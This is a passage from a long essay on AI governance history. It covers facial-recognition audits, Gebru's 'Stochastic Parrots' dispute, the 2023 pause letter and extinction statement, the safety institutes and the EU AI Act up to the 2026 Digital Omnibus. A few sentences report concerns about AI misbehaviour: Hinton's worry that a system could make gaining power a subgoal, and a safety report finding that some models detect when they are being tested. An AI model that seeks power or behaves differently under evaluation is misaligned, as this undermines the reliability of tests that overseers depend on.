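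The timing suggests that the protests were decisive. Amazon had resisted the audit, the researchers' letter and a campaign that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and nearly 100 other groups began in 2018. It gave way 16 days after Floyd's murder. IBM's letter named Floyd, and Congress was considering a police reform bill that would restrict facial recognition on federal body cameras. Mutale Nkonde, an AI policy adviser, said in the Berkman Klein Center's *The two-year fight to stop Amazon from selling face recognition* (2020) that IBM's move at that moment "really put Amazon in political danger".

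But the protests were about policing as a whole, and the audits help explain why companies responded by withdrawing this product. An analyst at the campaign group Access Now credited years of pressure from civil society and investors, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. Amazon would probably have kept selling to police that summer if there had been no protests, but it might not have faced a demand specific enough to grant without the research.

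### Which limits lasted

Congress never passed the national law that Microsoft had set as its condition. Amazon extended its pause in 2021 with no end date, the ACLU of Washington reported. Microsoft kept its restriction and in 2024 applied it to the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud. IBM signed a contract in 2023 to build the British government a biometrics system that can match faces.

Several governments relaxed their rules as concern about crime grew. Virginia effectively barred local police from using facial recognition in 2021, then allowed it under conditions a year later. New Orleans loosened its 2020 ban in 2022. California let a three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expire at the start of 2023. San Francisco and Boston kept their bans, but San Francisco officers have sometimes asked police elsewhere to run searches for them.

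Specialist firms also continued to supply the police, including Clearview AI, whose software searches billions of photographs copied from the web. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and daughters after a false match by another specialist firm's software. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone. By early 2025 reporters had found at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches.

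Police used facial recognition more widely in 2025 and 2026 than when the companies withdrew. American immigration agents began using a phone app in 2025 to identify people on the street. The British government announced in January 2026 that it planned to have 50 police vans that scan passing faces, up from 10. The European Union has prohibited such live scanning by police since February 2025, with exceptions for serious crimes. The best programs have become much more accurate since 2018, which weakens the objection that they misidentify people but not the objection to surveillance.

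Researchers achieved even this partial halt under favourable conditions. Anyone with an account could run the photographs through the programs and count the mistakes, so councillors had error rates to quote. The audits named a few large companies that had reputations to protect and earned most of their money from other products. Cities could act without waiting for Congress because they control their own police. The argument that regulation helps foreign rivals had little force, since those rivals gain nothing when Boston's police stop using facial recognition. People who fear a future catastrophe from AI have no comparable error rate to publish, and no city council can stop a company from training a model.

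### Stochastic Parrots and Gebru's departure from Google

Gebru, who by 2020 was co-leading Google's AI ethics team, next turned to language models. She wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) with the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and her Google co-lead Margaret Mitchell, who used a pseudonym. They asked whether language models were becoming too big. Training the models used a lot of energy, while the people most exposed to climate change benefited least from them. The training text came largely from the web, which over-represents some groups and contains abuse, and there was too much of it for anyone to document properly. The models also produced fluent sentences without reference to meaning, and readers might trust them as if a person had meant them. The four recommended weighing these harms before building a larger model and putting more effort into selecting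 and documenting data.

In November 2020, Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper was submitted for internal review only a day before its deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. By his account, Gebru set conditions for staying, including that Google tell her the names of everyone consulted in the review, and Google declined to meet them and accepted her resignation.

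Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. She said she had offered to agree on a leaving date after her holiday if the company refused her conditions. Google ended her employment at once, citing an email in which she had criticised its treatment of women and minority staff. Both sides agreed that she had set conditions and that Google chose the date. Members of her team said that reviewers often approved papers at short notice, and more than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. Gebru later founded an independent research institute.

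The dispute made Gebru, Bender and Mitchell leading voices among the present-harms critics. Andrew Ng had also wanted attention to move from distant dangers to current ones, but he was generally optimistic about the industry, whereas they wanted it to build less and be held more accountable. They argued that companies were already harming identifiable people, often those with the least power to object, and that evidence of this harm should guide policy. Their description of language models as parrots has held up less well than their warnings about bias and undocumented data, because newer models can solve problems whose answers are not in their training text. Gebru, Bender and Mitchell repeated their case in 2023, when a letter called for a pause in AI development and they criticised it for dwelling on hypothetical risks.

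## The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023

When Gebru and her co-authors warned about large language models in early 2021, few people outside the field had used one. That changed after the San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, put the technology into its search engine in February 2023, and Google hurried to release a rival. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model. Two weeks later some of the best-known AI researchers asked the companies to pause work on models stronger than GPT-4.

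### The request for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March and became public on 28 March. Its signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly.

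During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit how well companies followed them. Systems built under the rules should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof used in criminal courts. The developer would bear the burden of proof, much as the Wingspread group had proposed for new technologies in 1998. Other AI research could continue, including work to make existing models safer and more accurate.

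The signers also asked for seven longer-term measures: a regulator dedicated to AI; tracking of the most capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power; watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic; auditing and certification; legal liability for harm caused by AI; public money for safety research; and institutions that could cope with economic and political disruption.

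One of the signers' arguments came from OpenAI, which had recently written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. The signers replied, "That point is now."

Staff at the institute drafted the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. Everyone else first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. The number of signatures reached 27,565 by 5 May and later passed 30,000. The signers included Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the unworried AAAI panel of 2009, and Marc Rotenberg, once CPSR's Washington director. Elon Musk also signed, although he had registered his own AI company in March, the month the letter came out. Three DeepMind researchers were among the prominent signers, but the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic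 did not sign.

The pause letter leaked before its release date, and people falsely signed it as Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then began checking names.

A fixed end date also makes a pause harder to sustain. In the example of the two laboratories, each lab kept the agreement because it would lose the benefits of later cooperation if it cheated. In the last month of a six-month pause, no later cooperation remains, so each lab does better by racing. Both labs can foresee this, and since nothing they do in the fifth month will change the sixth, they do better by racing in the fifth month too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first. The agreement could still hold if the labs expected to deal with each other afterwards, or if racing alone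 gained them nothing. Otherwise it needs an outside enforcer, so the signers had good reason to include the government moratorium.

### Why people signed

That spring, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signers why they had signed. For their course paper, *Why They're Worried*, they emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signers. Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed had expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

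Some signatories wanted to alert regulators or the public. Others hoped to give companies an excuse to be careful, and the neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought this had worked a little, though he admitted that nobody could know. The signatories worried mostly about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, emotional attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies. A large majority did not fear an apocalypse.

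They all thought AI needed some regulation, but disagreed about how much. Perilli wanted OpenAI to let others examine its data and training methods, but did not want it to stop its work. James Koppel, a software researcher, opposed building anything more powerful than GPT-4, because he thought even a 1% chance of human extinction was too high.

The sample was small and self-selected, and many respondents were from MIT, so the proportions may not hold for the other signers. Still, the interviews show that the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many experts feared extinction or believed in the pause. They also weaken the charge that the signers were naive about what companies would do, since many of those interviewed did not expect a pause either.

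### The objection from present harms

The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Gebru, Bender and colleagues. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they agreed with several of the letter's proposals, including watermarks, and agreed that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about AI. But they thought that phrases like "powerful digital minds" served as advertising for the companies. They added that such language leads people to blame the machine for damage instead of its makers.

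Gebru and colleagues wanted people to focus on exploited workers, data taken without permission, the surge in synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They attributed the letter's priorities to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the distant future, which they called a dangerous ideology. They asked for laws that would require companies to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for what their products generate. They also wanted the people AI already affects to have a say, including migrants under automated surveillance and artists whose work companies had copied.

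In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", and that the letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million. This funding is a reason to examine the letter's argument closely, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

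The Future of Life Institute answered that it also cared about discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs, had supported rules to address them, and saw no need to choose between these and its other concerns. It suggested a compute threshold to make the limit precise. In response to the charge of hype, it conceded that it might be wrong about how soon machines would rival people at almost any task, but thought the consequences were too serious to ignore if it was right.

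Gebru and colleagues went too far in writing that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, because liability, audits and watermarks would all help with them. They were right that a pause in training would not affect any product already on sale. Their complaint about inflated capabilities is less convincing now that AI systems match or surpass skilled people in much of mathematics and programming, but this does not affect their argument about who should be accountable. The remaining disagreement is about which concerns should get politicians' attention. The two camps are rivals if politicians will pass only one AI law in a decade, but most of their demands are compatible if politicians will pass several.

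### The objection from lost benefits

Yann LeCun, who by then led AI research at Meta, and Andrew Ng attacked the proposal in an online conversation in April 2023. In the transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun calls it "a new wave of obscurantism". He was willing to regulate products that reach the public, as governments do with drugs and aircraft, but not research, because he saw research as how people learn to make technology safer. He compared the pause to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press, which he thought had turned a leading scientific region into a backwater. Ng added that a model better than GPT-4 would improve teaching and health care, so delay would do harm.

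LeCun and Ng both believed that machines as capable as people were still decades away. LeCun had no doubt that they would come, but he asked how anyone could design seat belts before there was a car. Ng thought they would take perhaps 50 years and could not see what a six-month pause would add. He accepted the biologists' pause of the 1970s because a laboratory virus could plausibly escape and infect people, but he saw no realistic way for an AI to escape human control. He therefore did not oppose every moratorium, and better evidence that an AI could escape should have changed his mind about this one.

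Ng also thought the pause was impractical. He argued that companies and countries were competing too hard to stop voluntarily, and that a law forcing them to stop would be "terrible innovation policy". The institute replied that only a handful of developers could train such models, and that a shared public commitment would relieve pressure those developers disliked.

Ng was right that the companies would not stop, but that does not show that a government could not have made them, and none tried. Training a model more powerful than GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, so it was easier to detect than most software work, though still hard to inspect abroad.

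LeCun's distinction between research and products has a gap, because a model can do damage before anyone sells it, for example if thieves copy it or it misbehaves while its developer uses it internally. When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, LeCun said a company should withdraw a product once a small trial had shown real harm. This approach, which is close to Thierer's position, works when the early harms are small and reversible.

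The argument about timing depends on how long the journey is forecast to take, since six months is 1% of 50 years but 10% of five. Models have since improved at reasoning and programming much faster than Ng's comparison implied, but progress has been slower on robots that do housework, one of LeCun's tests of real intelligence.

### The objection that the letter asked too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign for the opposite reason. In an essay TIME published on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month pause was better than nothing but that the signers understated the danger. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built an AI much smarter than people under present conditions. He argued that developers did not understand what happened inside their models, did not know how to make one care about human life, and could not learn by trial and error because the first serious failure would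 leave nobody to try again. AI research had taken more than 60 years to reach the capabilities of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long.

Yudkowsky therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his plan, states would shut down the big computing centres, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computation allowed for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built such a centre, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it from the air, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers thought he had proposed nuclear strikes. He explained that he meant conventional attacks on countries that might threaten nuclear retaliation, and cited Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

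Readers sympathetic to his fears argued about this on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. In the thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter said the plan made sense for someone 99% sure of doom but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the chance below 20%. Defenders pointed out that Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria had not led to war. Another commenter replied that both strikes were by a nuclear power on a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia.

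They could not agree because they started from different estimates of the risk. Suppose the plan halved the chance of extinction. For someone who put that chance at 99%, the plan would remove almost 50 percentage points of risk, which might justify a considerable danger of war. For someone who put it at 2%, the plan would remove only one point. That person would find the plan hard to defend if it also made nuclear war several points more likely, even though some people would probably survive such a war.

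The institute agreed that governance would take longer than six months to build, and hoped the pause would help gather political support for it. Koppel, who also feared extinction, thought the point was to find common ground among as many people as possible. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his plan, but thought it was more useful to describe honestly what safety required than to request something that seemed achievable.

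### Hinton leaves Google

In early May, Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75, and said in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* that his age was part of the reason. He praised Google's conduct and said his praise would be more credible now that he no longer worked there.

Hinton no longer believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. One reason was that thousands of copies of a digital model can study different things and immediately share what they learn, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned. He also worried that a system able to set its own intermediate goals might make gaining more power one of them.

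Despite his fear of extinction, he had refused to sign the pause letter and called a pause "utterly unrealistic" (Fortune (2023)). He accepted the race argument that if Americans stopped, the Chinese would not, and said it would be very hard to verify whether anyone was still working (BigDATAwire (2023)). He also thought AI would do more good than harm in the short term. He wanted companies to continue but to put comparable resources into controlling what they built.

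Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, responded to the new warnings in an Associated Press report by O'Brien and Grantham-Philips. She asked whose needs came first in these discussions, since AI was already harming some people more than others and deepening existing inequality.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word, one-sentence statement. Its signers wanted the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). They did not ask for a pause or propose any law, regulator or deadline.

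Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, kept the statement short on purpose. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a list of 30 possible measures would have diluted the message and divided people who shared the worry. He also wanted to correct the impression that only a handful of researchers were afraid, since many had told him privately that they were.

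The extinction statement attracted signers who had not signed the March letter, including Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It had more than 350 signers at first, far fewer than the pause letter, but the Center for AI Safety had confirmed each one by email or in person. Bengio and Russell signed both texts. Neither LeCun nor any of Meta's leaders signed the statement.

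The company heads gave up nothing by signing. Altman was also proposing government licences for the largest models and an international body like the one that inspects nuclear plants. Licences might make AI safer, but they would burden small competitors more than OpenAI. Critics who saw the March letter as advertising could say the same of this statement, since warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. Advertising does not explain why Hinton, who had just given up a job, or Bengio, who had no frontier model to sell, signed it. The statement is good evidence that leading researchers took the risk of extinction seriously, but it does not show how likely they thought extinction was or what they would give up to prevent it.

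### What followed in 2023

No pause took place. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took more computation than GPT-4. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024), who runs the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He also listed what governments had done since the letter, but the list does not prove that the letter caused those actions.

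The Senate hearings of 2023 were partly linked to the letter. On 16 May a subcommittee heard Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist who had signed the letter. Senators asked about the pause, and Altman replied that audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed delay. In July the same subcommittee questioned Amodei and two more signers, Bengio and Russell, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published by Josh Hawley's Senate office. The letter therefore put the pause on the senators' agenda, but ChatGPT had already made AI a subject they could hardly avoid, and Congress passed no law as a result. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Marcus complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough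 action".

President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further by requiring developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

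By Epoch AI's estimate, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the order's reporting threshold. The letter's signers had wanted to pause all training of models beyond GPT-4, whereas Biden's order let companies use five times as much computation without reporting it, and more if they reported it. The order (Federal Register, 2023) also called for a study of how AI might help people make biological weapons, guidance on labelling synthetic media, and a consultation on open weights. Several of these measures match the letter's list, but the order does not mention the letter, and OpenAI and several research groups were making similar proposals that year. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had also grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI.

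The clearest documented influence is on the British government. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak responded publicly to the extinction statement the day after it appeared, and a week later he announced an international summit on AI safety. On 26 October, six days before the summit opened, he quoted the statement in a speech, but said that people should not lose sleep over the risk and that Britain would not rush to regulate. The statement gave him a reason to hold the summit but, because it contained no specific demands, did not commit him to anything more.

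The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together but set no limits on development. Critics concerned with AI's present harms also had some influence. The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, argued in London that a faulty algorithm is an existential threat to an elderly man who loses his health insurance because of it.

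Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in the same week. The British institute grew from a taskforce that Sunak's government had announced in April with £100 million. The taskforce's chairman, the investor Ian Hogarth, had called that month for slowing the race to "God-like AI", and Bengio was one of its advisers. People who wanted AI to slow down thus helped to build an institute that tested models but had no power to stop their release. The American institute belonged to NIST, the standards agency that had measured errors in facial recognition, and depended on voluntary agreements with companies.

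The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review of the risks and chose Bengio to lead it. Experts nominated by about 30 countries advised on the review, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio's public warnings may have made him an obvious choice, but he was also one of the most cited computer scientists in the world.

### What is left in 2026

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports but never finalized it. As far as is publicly known, the first models to exceed 10^26 operations appeared only after the reporting requirement ended. State lawmakers have since used the same threshold in their own laws. Trump's order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access before a release (Washington Technology's *Trump signs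 AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026)). The order covers models based on their hacking ability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Both institutes have dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Both went on testing frontier models, so their priorities changed more than their methods. An international network of such institutes also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025.

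Later summits moved further from the purpose of the first. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. This was the closest the leading companies came to accepting a pause, though each would decide for itself when the condition applied. For the Paris summit in February 2025, the organisers replaced "safety" with "action" in the title. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about opportunity, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration. India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, which put much more emphasis on spreading the benefits of AI.

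The *International AI Safety Report* has stayed closest to the concerns of 2023. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, and about 100 experts worked on each. In the first, Bengio and his co-authors described an "evidence dilemma", which is Collingridge's dilemma applied to AI. The second edition noted that some models can detect when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. It also noted that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025. The United States backed the first edition but not the second. The experts' mandate covers evidence, not policy, so they do not say whether anyone should pause.

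## General-purpose models in the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the American and British governments relied largely on voluntary agreements with AI companies, while the European Union (EU) was already working on a law enforced by fines. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had not yet agreed on a text when ChatGPT appeared, so researchers and companies had an actual bill to argue over.

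### The risk tiers and the gap in the 2021 draft

The Act sorts most AI systems by how people use them. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law now bans nine practices, such as social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and building face databases from pictures scraped off the internet, as Clearview AI had done. Developers may sell high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for loans, if they control the risks, document how the systems work and let people oversee them. Companies that run chatbots must tell users they are talking to a machine. The makers of most other software, such as spam filters, have no new duties.

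This works for a program that sorts job applications, because its developer knows what it is for. A large language model can write a poem, rank applicants or answer a medical question, so it did not fit any tier. The Mozilla Foundation pointed out that the 2021 draft effectively exempted the developers of such models from several requirements. A firm that turned one into a recruitment tool would have had to meet them, although it could neither inspect the training data nor fix the model.

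France was among the first to try to bring general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. In May 2022, while it chaired the Council, it proposed rules for these models whatever their use, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. But in November 2023, France led the opposition to such rules.

### The fight over foundation models

In April 2023 Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and other researchers published a brief arguing that the EU AI Act should cover general-purpose AI. It had more than 50 signatories. They argued that some harms arise while a company builds a model, for example when it gathers people's data without permission, and that nobody who later uses or builds on the model can undo them. They also wanted to stop developers from passing on all responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The same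 month, 12 members of the European Parliament called for rules on powerful general-purpose AI, as SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) reported. In June the Parliament approved a version of the Act with duties for the makers of all foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products.

More than 150 executives, including the heads of Siemens and Renault, objected in an open letter on 30 June, according to Fortune (2023). Yann LeCun also signed, as did the three founders of Mistral AI, a French company only a few months old. The letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw. Cédric O, one of the organisers, had been President Emmanuel Macron's minister for digital affairs and was by then an adviser to Mistral and one of its owners.

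The executives accepted more regulation than the headlines suggested. They said governments must enforce safety testing before release, a duty of care in development and labels on AI-generated content. They objected to writing detailed duties into law when "we know very little about the real risks". They wanted the law to state broad principles and an expert body to work out and revise the details. This approach seems consistent with David Collingridge's preference for decisions that people could correct later.

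LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open training data, organised a letter from scientists, institutes and businesses. The signatories warned that heavy rules would endanger research freedom and European security, since China, Russia and the United States would not restrict themselves as much (Hahn, in *Top researchers on the AI Act*).

On 10 November 2023 the final negotiations stalled. Eight days later France, Germany and Italy's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) began to circulate in Brussels. The three governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, so the law should leave the models to "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would have to publish a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and test results. There would be no sanctions at first. They could follow only if developers repeatedly broke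 the code of conduct without correcting themselves, and after a further study of the failures.

France and Germany each had a model developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Aleph Alpha's founder opposed any regulation of the underlying technology. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told TIME that rules for applications were the only enforceable ones and Europe's only way to prevent regulatory capture by American companies.

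Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) argued in *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle*, a Le Monde column that 11 other specialists also signed, that regulating foundation models would help European industry. They wrote that Europe was strong in industries like aircraft, cars and health care, where customers pay for reliability. If the law exempted foundation models, manufacturers in these industries would be responsible for faults in models they had not built and could not fix. The column called for independent experts to test models before release and regularly afterwards. Its signatories expected compliance to become a label of trust that would help European developers.

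Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, and others objected to self-regulation in a letter to the three leaders, the AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023). They said it rewards companies that take risks by spending little on safety and disadvantages those that take safety seriously. Other experts told the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be "a historic failure", according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023).

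Gebru and Yoshua Bengio had been on opposite sides of the 2023 pause letter, but both wanted the Act to cover foundation models. Worries about stolen data and about catastrophe can both be reasons to hold developers accountable. Davies (2023), in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, reported a poll in which more than two thirds of Europeans supported regulating these models, though the campaign group that commissioned the poll wanted that result.

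The three governments' argument was reasonable for discrimination in hiring, which depends on what an employer does with a model. It is much weaker for a model that can help someone attack a power grid, because attackers will not register as providers of a high-risk application, and only the developer can make the model harder to use in this way.

### What the law requires

In December 2023 the negotiators agreed to keep the two-tier system that France, Germany and Italy had opposed, and to make both tiers binding. The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

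Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must document it, give the firms that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model freely under an open licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model is classified as posing systemic risk.

A model belongs in the upper tier if it poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

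Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took twice as much computation as the Act's threshold, so the threshold is just below the level at which the pause letter's signers wanted to stop. It is a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. A compute threshold is easy to check but becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. The Commission can therefore adjust the threshold or place a smaller model in the upper tier.

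The Act does not impose a pause or require a licence. Developers decide whether to release a model, although the Commission can later order it off the market. Research before release is exempt, much as LeCun had wanted. The Act largely does not cover models that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, however capable they are. It also does not require independent tests of every foundation model, which Bengio and colleagues had asked for, but it is still far closer to their proposals than to the three governments' paper.

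### The Code of Practice

Requirements such as assessing and mitigating systemic risks are too general for an engineer to follow, so the Commission had independent experts draft a more detailed code of practice, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. The code appeared on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

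The safety chapter concerns only models in the upper tier. Their developers must examine four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They decide in advance how much risk they would accept, setting most of the limits themselves, and then test the model against those limits. If the risk is too high, they may not go ahead until they have reduced it. Sixteen companies made similar promises in Seoul in 2024, but now a regulator reads the developers' reports. Bengio, who had asked for a general pause in 2023, helped write these rules two years later, which can require a company to hold back a particular model.

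Twenty-six companies had signed the code by early August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went well beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. None of the first signatories was Chinese. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them.

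Signing the code gives a company less protection than following a harmonised standard, a technical specification that the EU has officially recognised. Companies that follow such a standard can presume that they comply with the corresponding part of the law. The code does not give signatories this benefit, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

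### From "stop the clock" to the Digital Omnibus

On 3 July 2025, a week before the code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act's main duties for two years. The companies included Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, though Mistral later signed the code. The Commission refused at first, and the duties for general-purpose models applied on schedule on 2 August.

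The companies had a legitimate complaint about the rules for high-risk systems. In May 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to work out what those rules meant in practice by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extension to August. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. A firm selling recruitment software therefore knew that its product would have to be accurate and robust, but had no official measure of how accurate was enough.

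In November 2025 the European Commission gave way on this point in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026. The final law, which delayed many of the high-risk rules, took effect on 27 July, six days before those rules would have applied. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to missing standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

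| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
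| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

For some systems, the delay will last much longer than the table shows. If a company first sells a recruitment system in November 2027, it can generally keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. The Omnibus also softened a duty to train staff in using AI and took most machinery out of the Act's direct scope. But it added a ban and gave the Commission's AI Office more power to supervise systems that developers build on their own models.

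The Omnibus kept the duties for the most capable models, which the governments of France, Germany and Italy had tried to remove in 2023. The rules it postponed, on jobs, credit and schooling, are the ones that matter most to critics concerned with AI's present harms. The Omnibus also failed to satisfy those who think Europe regulates too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought Brussels had only gained time.

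### What the data protection law cost

The best measurements of the economic cost of European regulation come from an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed how organisations handle personal data since May 2018. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. Relative to the American figures, the number of European deals a week fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised in a deal by 39.6%. Their data covered only about four months under the law, so some investors may just have been waiting to see how it worked. An American tax cut that took effect in January 2018 may also have widened the gap.

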